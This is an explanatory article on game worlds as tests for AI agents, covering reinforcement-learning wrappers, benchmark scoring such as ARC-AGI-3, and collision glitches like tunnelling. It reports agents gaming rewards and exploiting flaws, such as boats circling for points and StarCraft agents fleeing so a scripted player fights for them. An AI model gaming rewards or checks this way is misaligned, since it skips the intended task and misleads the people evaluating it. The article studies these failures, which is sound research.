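# Game worlds as tests for AI agents, and the glitches and exploits found in them

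## How a game becomes a test for an agent, and what counts as an exploit

An AI agent is a program that receives observations from a world and chooses actions in it. Researchers train and test agents in Go, poker, Atari games, large commercial games such as StarCraft II and Minecraft, and small simulated worlds that laboratories build themselves. Many of these worlds have flaws, such as a gap in a wall, a physics calculation that produces energy from nothing, or a score that keeps rising after progress has stopped. Human players have looked for such flaws for decades, often to finish a game faster, and agents also find them, usually without being asked to.

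### The loop and the wrapper

An agent receives an observation of the game, such as the pixels on the screen or a list of positions, and picks an action, such as pressing a button. The game then updates its state and returns the next observation and a number called the reward. This loop repeats until the episode ends because the agent has won, died or run out of time, and a reset returns the game to a starting state. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error on this loop. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it picks actions, to increase the total reward.

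A commercial game does not come with this loop. It displays images for a person, takes input from a controller and isn't built to report a reward. Researchers therefore write a wrapper, a layer of software that supplies observations, actions, rewards and resets, and they call the game and wrapper together an environment. Their choices for these four things are often quite far from the original game, because a game that teaches people well may give a learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that rewarding only a win is useless for training, so researchers commonly use the game's score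 instead, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends levels.

Time limits are another such choice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that a University of Freiburg team ended episodes at 100,000 frames when training agents on the Atari game Q\*bert. At sixty frames, or game updates, a second, that is a little under half an hour of play.

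If the player is a language model, a network trained to produce text, it usually also has a harness, which is software that gives the model its prompts, its memory and any tools it may use while playing. The wrapper and the harness are both ordinary code, and either can have bugs.

### Why researchers use games

Games take few resources to run, often run faster than real time, and require perception, planning, navigation and reasoning about other players. Dharna and colleagues add that designers have spent years tuning many of them so that people learn skills in a sensible order. Resetting a game gives every agent the same test, and because the game keeps score, nobody has to judge the play by watching it.

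These features also make games good places to find flaws by accident. Games run fast, so an agent can play many episodes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained each agent for a million steps on boards of at most ten cells by ten, with no episode longer than 100 steps. Each agent therefore played at least 10,000 episodes. An accident that happens on average once in 10,000 episodes has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in that many, and a million steps is a short run. The reset then brings back the situation in which the accident happened, so the agent can have it again. If the accident raised the score, training makes it more likely, regardless of how the agent got the points.

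Agents also lack the common sense or feel for how objects behave that leads human players to respect limits nobody wrote into the code. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the only limits on an agent are the ones the code enforces.

### Intended rules and implemented rules

Leike and colleagues describe an environment as a Markov decision process, in standard RL notation. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives a number for each state and action. Each episode starts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

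R is what the code pays. Leike and colleagues set beside it a hidden function R\*, which scores what the designer wanted and which the agent never observes. One of their grids is a boat race. Every time the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction it receives a reward of 3, while R\* measures how far it has really travelled round the track. An agent that shuttles back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much reward as one that drives laps, and gets nowhere. (The trick does not even pay better. R simply fails to tell the two apart, which is enough to spoil the test.)

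Their notation puts a star only on the reward. For games with glitches, it helps to put one on the transition function too. T\* is then the game as the designer believes it works, and T is the game as the code runs it. Likewise, R\* is the intended reward and R is the implemented one. An exploit is a run that T allows but T\* does not, or that R rewards but R\* does not.

Suppose a grid has a wall between the start and the goal. The intended route goes around the wall and takes 12 steps. One cell of the wall looks solid, but the programmer forgot to make it block movement, and the route through it takes 4 steps. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor γ is 0.99, the value the gridworld agents used.

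| Route | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Round the wall | 12 | 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 |
| Through the gap | 4 | 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96 |

An untrained agent wanders and occasionally reaches the goal, and the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. Once the agent has tried both routes often enough, it learns to take the shorter one, because that route's discounted return is 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the longer one, and the algorithm takes nothing else into account. The result doesn't depend on discounting. Leike and colleagues give a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and subtract 1 for every step, so the shorter route earns 46 and the longer one 38.

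The gap doesn't have to be reliable either. Suppose it lets the agent through with probability p on each attempt, and a failed attempt takes one step. The gap route is then worth γ³ · pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ), which is more than the long route is worth once p is above about 0.11. If a failed attempt ended the episode with no reward, p would have to be above 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. How attractive a glitch is therefore depends a good deal on what happens when an attempt fails.

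In this example, R and R\* agree because the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal, so the fault is entirely in T. In the boat race, every move is legal and the fault is in R.

The definition is weak because nobody writes T\* down, and a designer has beliefs only about the situations that came to mind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat simulator bugs this way, as false assumptions about the world that mostly nobody made consciously. T\* is therefore undefined for many strange runs until somebody watches the run and objects.

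A surprising move is not necessarily an exploit. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that professionals at first took for an operator's mistake. The move was legal and good. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as undesirable tricks and say there is no objective way to separate them. They are probably right about video games whose only full rulebook is the source code, but their view seems too pessimistic for Go, where the rules are short and complete and illegal moves are easy to identify.

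### Bug, glitch, exploit, reward hacking

A bug is a fault in a game's code or data, whether or not anyone notices its effects. A glitch is visible behaviour that the designers did not intend. An exploit, in ordinary use, is the repeatable use of a glitch or an oversight to gain an advantage. An unintended run, in the sense of the formal definition, therefore counts as an exploit only if the player can repeat it and gain from it. For example, a character falling through the floor once and dying is a glitch but not an exploit.

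An agent can exploit a game without relying on a bug. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and the game was working exactly as built.

Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward or the success check, without doing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, which would include using the gap in the wall. Leike and colleagues use "reward gaming" for exploiting loopholes in the reward, and Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for exploiting flaws in either the reward or the environment. The narrow sense of reward hacking is worth keeping because it distinguishes agents that never reached the goal from those that reached it in an unintended way.

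### Does the repair belong in the reward or in the world?

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by what a researcher would have to change to stop the behaviour. The flaw was in the reward if the researcher would have to change what the agent is rewarded for, and in the environment if they would have to fix a bug or add a missing constraint. Simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to ride on top of boxes exploited a flaw in the environment, because the problem was in the physics.

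They call the boundary between a fault of the world and a fault of the reward fuzzy, and the grid is an example. The obvious repair is to fill in the missing cell, but the designer could instead leave the gap open and penalise the agent 0.1 for stepping into it. If the agent does that two steps into the run, the short route's score drops from 0.96 to about 0.86, and the long route scores higher again. The agent's original behaviour is the same either way, but it counts as a fault of the world under the first repair and a fault of the reward under the second.

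Dharna and colleagues describe two cases that could fit more than one of their categories. In one, early builds of the hide-and-seek world had no edge to the play area, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and back away behind it forever, and they always won. The world's developers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a problem with the environment, but admit that they could easily have classified it as a problem with the reward.

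The other case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which separate RL agents each control one unit in a small battle. The agents learned to run out of the zone where they controlled their units. StarCraft II's built-in scripted player then took over and fought fairly well. The designers changed the logic at the boundary, so the case counts as an environment flaw. If they had instead penalised the agents for the handover, it would have counted as reward hacking, as Dharna and colleagues say.

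So the test classifies repairs more than behaviour, and it is of little use for an exploit that nobody has fixed yet. It can still help whoever has to fix the exploit, because one kind of repair is more reliable than the other. Filling the gap removes the short route whatever the rewards are, while a penalty works only if it makes the short route worth less than the long one. If the reward at the goal doubles and the penalty stays at 0.1, the short route is worth about 1.82 and the long one about 1.77, so the agent goes through the gap again.

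Lehman and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction eight years earlier for evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs or simulated creatures and keep the ones that do best on a score called the fitness function. They separated "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution finds and uses a bug. They classified robots in the video game NERO that learned to wiggle up vertical walls as unintended debugging.

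Whether an exploit counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use an Atari game to compare learning algorithms, a loophole is as good a solution as any other, and finding one is a sign of a strong algorithm. The loophole becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to do the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues also expect this problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a weak learner may stay closer to the intended behaviour only because it fails to find an intricate loophole.

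### What kind of evidence there is

Most general knowledge about such behaviour comes from collections of cases, of which three matter most. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, began a running list on her blog, which had about 60 entries by April 2020, taken from older lists and contributions by other researchers. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and ten from the public record.

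The numbers cannot be added together because the collections overlap, with the CoastRunners boat appearing repeatedly. They also share authors, with Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all having co-written *AI Finds A Way*. The collections are not mainly about games. By a simple count, three of the 32 evolutionary anecdotes take place in games, and eight of the 26 newer ones describe exploits in video games or in a simulated game such as hide-and-seek.

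The selection is also biased in two directions. The 2026 call asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so dull exploits were unlikely to be included and agents that played as intended were excluded. Researchers who find an exploit also usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the version that worked, a habit Lehman and colleagues describe. As a result, a great many cases are never published. It is unclear how far the two effects cancel out.

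A well-documented case shows that a particular flaw existed and that a particular method found it, often with enough detail to see how. It doesn't show how often agents exploit flaws, because none of the collections records how many agents trained in the same worlds without exploiting anything. Twenty-six chosen stories therefore can't support the claim by Dharna and colleagues that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. Lehman and colleagues were more careful and left the question of prevalence to future work. They suggested a survey of practitioners, but noted that it would still depend on researchers' own reports of having been surprised.

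## What researchers measure in game worlds

Game tests differ in what the agent sees, what it can do and how researchers score its play. These choices determine which abilities a score reflects and affect which exploits can raise it. For example, an agent scored by how far it gets earns credit for any route, including one that relies on a glitch.

### From Atari scores to language models

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, turned dozens of Atari games into environments with one shared interface. The agent sees the screen, moves a joystick, presses a button and receives the game's points as reward. This let researchers run the same learning algorithm on very different games. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a fixed series of moves. Minecraft has no score, so researchers choose the goals,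 such as mining a diamond. StarCraft II adds an opponent and hidden information, and the software researchers usually use to connect agents to the game provides structured data about the map and units, with or without a picture.

In most of this work, researchers trained an agent on the same game they tested it on. But language models already have broad training on text and images, and researchers usually test them on a game without training them further.

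### Pixels, text and pauses

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal, and gives them very little help. The model receives the raw screen, the controls and the goal, and replies with key presses. It may keep written notes, but it may not use maps drawn over the screen, hints from people or data from the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the old console or computer. A person completed the first levels of a few games with the same information to check that it was enough to play the games.

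Most of these games run in real time, and the models of early 2025 were so slow that the scene had changed by the time they answered. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the emulator while the model thinks. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48 per cent of the full test and 1.6 per cent of the Lite version. The two versions use different games, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but the model did poorly even with the pauses, so slow answers clearly weren't the only problem.

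To track progress, Zhang and colleagues used frames from walkthrough videos as checkpoints, choosing videos that list when each level ends. They reduced each frame to a perceptual hash, a short code that is nearly the same for images that look alike. During play, software compares every frame with these codes and finds the furthest checkpoint the agent has reached. The score is that checkpoint's position in the video as a share of its length, so a checkpoint 30 minutes into a three-hour walkthrough gives a score of about 17 per cent.

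This method works without access to a game's code, but it gives credit for the point an agent reaches, regardless of how it got there. An agent that slipped through a wall and came out two hours into the walkthrough would get credit for the whole two hours. The GameWorld benchmark checks the game's own state instead, which avoids mistaking one screen for another that looks similar. But a state check can still give credit for a skipped section unless it also covers the steps in between.

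*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) helps models through a harness that researchers can switch on or off. In puzzle games such as Tetris and Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto targets), one module reads the position from the game's code and describes it in text, such as "Box at (2,3)". Another records recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. Without the harness, 60 per cent of runs by models that can process images beat random play, compared with 86.7 per cent of runs with it.

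The harness makes models easier to tell apart, but it also changes the test, because a model that reads a table of coordinates no longer has to interpret the picture. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, the harness uses another language model, OpenAI's o3, to describe the scene, so a model's score depends partly on how well o3 describes it.

Other benchmarks vary the games more than the method. Orak gives agents a common interface to twelve commercial games. The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition, had one track for battles between agents and another for finishing a Pokémon game quickly.

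### How ARC-AGI-3 scores games without instructions

A language model playing Doom can draw on what people have written about the game, such as what the gun is for. The benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is designed to remove that advantage. The foundation set up a small studio to make games unlike existing ones, with no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and the game waits for each action. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal.

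There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for unfamiliar environments, counts 183 levels in the public games. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The developers ran random players on every game for up to a million steps to find crashes and accidental wins. They wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They accepted lucky wins on tutorial levels, and random play beats one tutorial level once in 355 attempts. Such tests find shortcuts that an agent could stumble into, but may miss shortcuts that take some thought.

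The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and it compares the agent's number of actions with that of people seeing the game for the first time. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between them. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and takes roughly the middle one, for example the third of five. If that person needed h actions and the agent needed a, the agent's score for the level is

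S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A level that it doesn't finish scores zero. (The foundation's printed formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. So does *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on the public games.)

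The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with weight 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. Suppose an agent in a five-level game, where the weights add up to 15, matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, which gives a level score of 0.25, and fails the fifth. It earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent, which is below the cap of 10/15, or about 67 per cent, for finishing four levels.

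The foundation chose the 115 per cent limit partly with exploits in mind. Its example is a level that takes a person 20 actions but takes an agent only 2 because it has found a trick. Without a limit, that level's score would outweigh the rest of the game. With the limit, the trick still earns full marks and a little extra, which can offset wasted actions on other levels. The scoring keeps an exploit from distorting the average, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that understood the level from one that got around it.

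To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4 per cent for that level. That seems right for the last level, but an agent stopped on an earlier level could miss all the later ones, which carry more weight.

The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation sent games that failed this test back to their developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public play logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The squared formula partly explains this low average, since someone who finishes every level with 1.4 times the baseline number of actions scores only about 51 per cent.

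### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

At launch, frontier models scored almost nothing. Eight months later, the best score was 100 per cent.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's minimal set-up |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's minimal set-up |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's minimal set-up |
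| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. The July record comes from *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which tested the model at only one level of reasoning effort on this benchmark because time was short. The November figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the list should not be read as showing progress from the 62.7.

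At launch, the foundation said its official tests used no harness. It gave each model a short instruction to win and no tools. But software still had to carry text from one turn to the next, so the tests did use a harness in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The foundation kept it simple because people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness and raise the score without improving the model.

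The foundation had good evidence for this. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on public games that the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness from Duke University and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness.

OpenAI objected that a plain harness can also hide what a model can do. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had reviewed recorded games to find where models failed. OpenAI's staff did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of its confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest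 messages.

OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but both settings are general features of its products and contain nothing about these games.

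ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But using the same settings for every model can still favour some of them. If one company trains its model to rely on stored reasoning and another trains its model to write everything down, a harness that keeps only visible notes favours the second model.

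By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it compares a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Both sets of scores below are for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
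| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter come from different effort settings, max and high respectively. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Effort hardly changes the score with the adapter but changes it a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because the model then has to work out part of the game again on each turn.

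Oddly, the setting with no reasoning also scores much higher than low reasoning effort in the Standard column. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, where the harness can keep that work. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the Standard score partly measures how much of its thinking a model writes down.

Memory also made the runs cheaper. The adapter's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. On the combinations of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

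GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 on the Standard harness, where it had to manage its own notes, and 99.9 with the adapter, which gave it memory designed by its maker. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the one for comparing companies. The adapter result is closer to what a customer using the full product would get, and it shows that Astra's lower Standard score was not due to difficulty with the puzzles themselves.

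Mixing the two gives misleading comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large for two months. Strands Agents, a software vendor, reports an even higher score for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own harness in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The result is self-reported and advertises the vendor's product, so it carries much less weight than ARC Prize's tests.

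Harnesses with tools change the task further. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep programs away from other systems. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing them with Astra would not be a comparison under equal conditions.

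### Long Pokémon runs

In 2025, a developer known as Joel Z streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes people dozens of hours. The model finished the game twice, and the faster run took 406.5 hours. The same model failed to reach the first checkpoint of the similar Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Joel Z's harness marked the squares the character could walk on, built a map from the game's memory and provided pathfinding tools. He also changed it during play and sometimes gave the model direct instructions, such as to stay on a certain floor. A run like this is useful for observing behaviour, such as what a model does when it is lost for days, but researchers can't rank models from one or two runs with a changing harness.

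Some of that behaviour bears directly on exploits. In Anthropic's stream of Pokémon Red the same year, Claude was stuck in a cave and deliberately let all its Pokémon faint. When that happens, the game moves the player to a Pokémon Center, a place for healing. Claude expected to arrive at the one in the next town, which would have been a shortcut past the cave. But the game uses the last Center the player visited, so Claude ended up back on the side it had come from. Human speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, lose on purpose in the same way when they want to go back.

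Later runs needed less help. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the first games, with a harness that supplied only images. Strands Agents describes a similar run by Claude Fable 5. These runs avoid one complaint about Joel Z's run, that the software was doing the seeing and navigating. OpenAI doesn't give the number of hours or failed attempts, so its report doesn't show how reliably the model can finish the game. The runs are also a reason not to treat VideoGameBench's launch scores as a measure of current models.

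### Walkthroughs in the training data

Maps, guides and transcripts for Pokémon, Doom and Super Mario have been on the internet for decades. A language model was probably trained on many of them, so its score in these games may partly reflect memory.

*LMGAME-BENCH* tests this directly in two games. For Super Mario Bros., it gives models shuffled frames from the first level and asks for the correct order. A few models did this moderately well, but they were not consistently the better players. For Ace Attorney, it measures how closely a model's output resembles transcripts fans posted online. In that game, closer resemblance was strongly associated with higher scores.

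That alone doesn't prove that memory produced the scores, since a stronger model might be better both at recalling text and at solving cases. The benchmark's designers therefore disguised names, reworded the text and required the models to reason through each case. The relationship between recall and scores disappeared, and the ranking instead followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning, so memory had probably been helping. The result also shows that researchers can reduce the problem while still using the game, at least when the game is mostly text.

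Memorised solutions are less of a concern in a game such as Tetris, which has so many possible positions. Researchers can also use games that the model can't have read about. VideoGameBench keeps three of its ten test games secret. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model couldn't have learned from most written guides to the sequel, but it may have had useful knowledge of the first game.

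New games also stop being new once they are public. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on all its public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them can mean. The foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard. Researchers outside the foundation often have only these games, and the tests in *VISTA* and *Schema* both use them.

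Keeping the test games private prevents a model from simply replaying known solutions, but a company could still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In those puzzles, numbers stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning without being told the code. This is fairly good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles, but not that it had memorised the answers.

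The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. That should reduce the effect of training on similar games, but can't rule it out. The scores alone don't show whether the rise from 0.5 to 100 per cent reflects better general reasoning, better memory between turns, practice on similar games or a mixture of these.

Players document glitches as carefully as they document levels, so a language model that walks through a wall in a famous game may have learned where the gap is from a written guide. Researchers could claim that the model discovered the glitch only if they used a game, or at least a flaw, that nobody had written about.

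### Does skill carry over to other games?

An agent can learn one game very well and be helpless in the next. The Duke harness, which people built, is one example, and agents that learn by themselves can have the same problem. In a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3, the winner used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited and scored 6.71 per cent. Both searched widely for a winning combination, which would work on many small games without much understanding of any of them. The efficiency score penalises this method heavily, which is one of the better arguments for counting actions.

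There is also evidence that learning can transfer between tasks. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris improved a language model's performance in other games, as well as on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Blocksworld and WebShop still have clear rules and a definite success check, so the results are stronger evidence about planning than about ordinary work.

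On ARC Prize's own benchmark, Astra, with the Provider Adapter and at max effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way.

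## Gaps in world geometry

A game draws a wall from one set of data and blocks movement with another. Players get through walls when the two don't match, or when the code that tests for contact uses a simplified check. Speedrunners have documented these failures in great detail, and a reinforcement learning agent at the game company Electronic Arts learned to use one of them.

### What makes a wall solid

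The player sees a mesh, a shell of small triangles with pictures on them, but bumps into a separate, invisible shape called a collider. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, notes in its manual that a collider doesn't have to match the mesh, because a rough approximation is often more efficient and looks the same in play. The *Overview* of Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, compares the engine's bodies to moving billboards that carry the artwork.

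Either surface can exist without the other. In Super Mario 64, a 1996 Nintendo game, some walls have colliders but are not drawn. *Invisible wall*, a page on the game's player-run wiki, Ukikipedia, lists them as intended barriers. A wall drawn without a collider looks solid, but characters and objects pass through it.

In every frame, a simple game moves each body by its velocity multiplied by the length of the frame, tests whether the body now overlaps a collider, and if so pushes it out, usually along the shortest path.

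Super Mario 64 follows this pattern with some extra rules, which Ukikipedia's *Surface* (2023) describes. The code classes a triangle as a wall only if it is within about 0.6 degrees of vertical, and classes the rest as floors or ceilings. Each kind has a zone in which it acts on Mario. A wall's zone extends 50 units on either side, and a floor's extends from 78 units below its surface to 100 units above. The code splits each frame's movement into four quarter steps and checks for contact after each one. If a quarter step would end with no floor beneath Mario, the code treats that position as out of bounds and cancels the step.

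In the level Cool, Cool Mountain, a door at the bottom of the slope works from both sides, according to HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years*. It appears to work in one direction only because the wall around it pushes Mario away before he gets close enough to open it.

### Tunnelling

The overlap test checks only where a body is at the end of a move. A fast body can therefore be in front of a wall in one frame and behind it in the next, without overlapping it at either check. Programmers call this tunnelling.

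Take a body of width w moving straight at a wall of thickness d. Its front edge starts a distance g from the wall, and it moves a distance s in one frame. To get past unnoticed, it has to cover the distance to the wall, then the thickness of the wall, and then its own width, so that its rear edge is clear on the far side:

s > g + d + w.

Tunnelling is easiest when the body starts right against the wall, where g is zero. It is therefore possible once the body moves more than d + w in one frame, which at f frames a second means a speed above f(d + w).

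At 60 frames a second, a point moving at 20 metres a second covers 0.33 metres per frame, which is enough to skip a wall 0.2 metres thick. A body 0.4 metres wide has to move more than 0.6 metres per frame to skip the same wall, which requires a speed above 36 metres a second. At 30 frames a second, it requires a speed above 18 metres a second.

Above the threshold, tunnelling also depends on how far the body is from the wall in the last frame before it reaches it. If every distance from 0 to s is equally likely, the chance of getting through is 1 − (d + w)/s. The point at 20 metres a second gets through 40 per cent of the time, and the 0.4-metre body at 40 metres a second gets through 10 per cent. A tester who walks up to the wall a few times could easily miss a flaw like this, but an agent that runs into it thousands of times would probably find it.

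*Tunneling explained* (2010) points out that bullets are the standard example of tunneling because they are small and fast. Characters can also tunnel if they move fast enough. TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns (runs that players build input by input in an emulator to finish in as few frames as possible), describes a case in Super Mario 64. To get past the water in the castle moat, the speedrunners built up several thousand units of backward speed. A jump at that speed moves Mario far enough vertically to cross the full depth of the water in one frame.

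### Testing the path as well as the end point

Making the wall thicker is the fix that takes the least computation. Corona Labs, which makes a game development kit, tells developers to make static bodies extra thick if they turn off more careful collision testing. A game can also update its physics more often, but this soon takes a lot of computation. A bullet one centimetre long travelling at 900 metres a second would need about 4,300 updates a second to be sure of hitting a 0.2-metre wall, 71 times as many as in a game that updates 60 times a second.

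Continuous collision detection tests the path instead. In the sweep-based version that Unity describes, the engine projects the body forward along its velocity and calculates when it would first touch something. It moves the body to the point of contact, calculates its new velocity and sweeps again for the rest of the frame. A body 0.1 metres from a wall and moving at 40 metres a second would hit after 0.0025 seconds, 15 per cent of the way through a frame, and the engine would stop it there.

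Every sweep takes processor time, so Unity (2023) defaults to the ordinary end-point test, which it calls by far the least demanding. Box2D sweeps moving bodies against fixed ones by default, but against other moving bodies only if the developer marks them as "bullets". Safari Books Online's *Preventing tunneling* warns of heavy performance problems if every body is marked. It marks only projectiles and some particles, because characters normally don't move fast enough to need it.

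That is a sensible compromise, but it depends on characters moving at normal speeds. A glitch that makes a character move far too fast can therefore let it pass through walls, even though the walls have no fault.

Speculative detection takes less computation than sweeping and creates contacts before the bodies touch. It also handles rotation, such as a pinball flipper swinging into a ball. But according to Unity's *Speculative CCD*, it can miss collisions and can also predict false ones that knock a body off course. Unity's bug report *Rigidbody tunnels through static collider when using Sweep-based Collision Detection* describes projectiles that passed through fixed walls even with sweeping turned on, a fault reproduced in versions from 2018 to 2020.

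### Missing surfaces

If a wall has no collider, collision tests can't detect it, so players and agents can walk through it every time, at any speed.

A missing surface can also trap the player. In Super Mario 64, a ceiling's zone extends upwards until it meets a floor. In the American version of the level Rainbow Ride, the top of a chimney has no floor, so the ceiling's zone continues upwards without end. Ukikipedia reports that if Mario slides into this zone, he can't move again.

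### Seams

Most floors and walls are made of many pieces, and the joins between them can block a body that should pass or let through one that should be stopped.

Box2D's *Ghost Collisions* (2020) explains the blocking case with a box sliding along a flat floor made of two edges. The box slightly overlaps the second edge when it reaches it. If the shortest way out is backwards instead of up, the engine pushes the box back and it stops. Box2D addresses this with the chain shape, which joins the edges so that the engine treats them as one surface.

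The chain shapes used as a remedy are hollow, so they don't push out a player who gets inside the ground. *Dealing with Ghost Collisions* adds that bodies tunnel through them more easily when continuous detection is off. A line, unlike a solid block, has no thickness in which the engine can detect an overlap.

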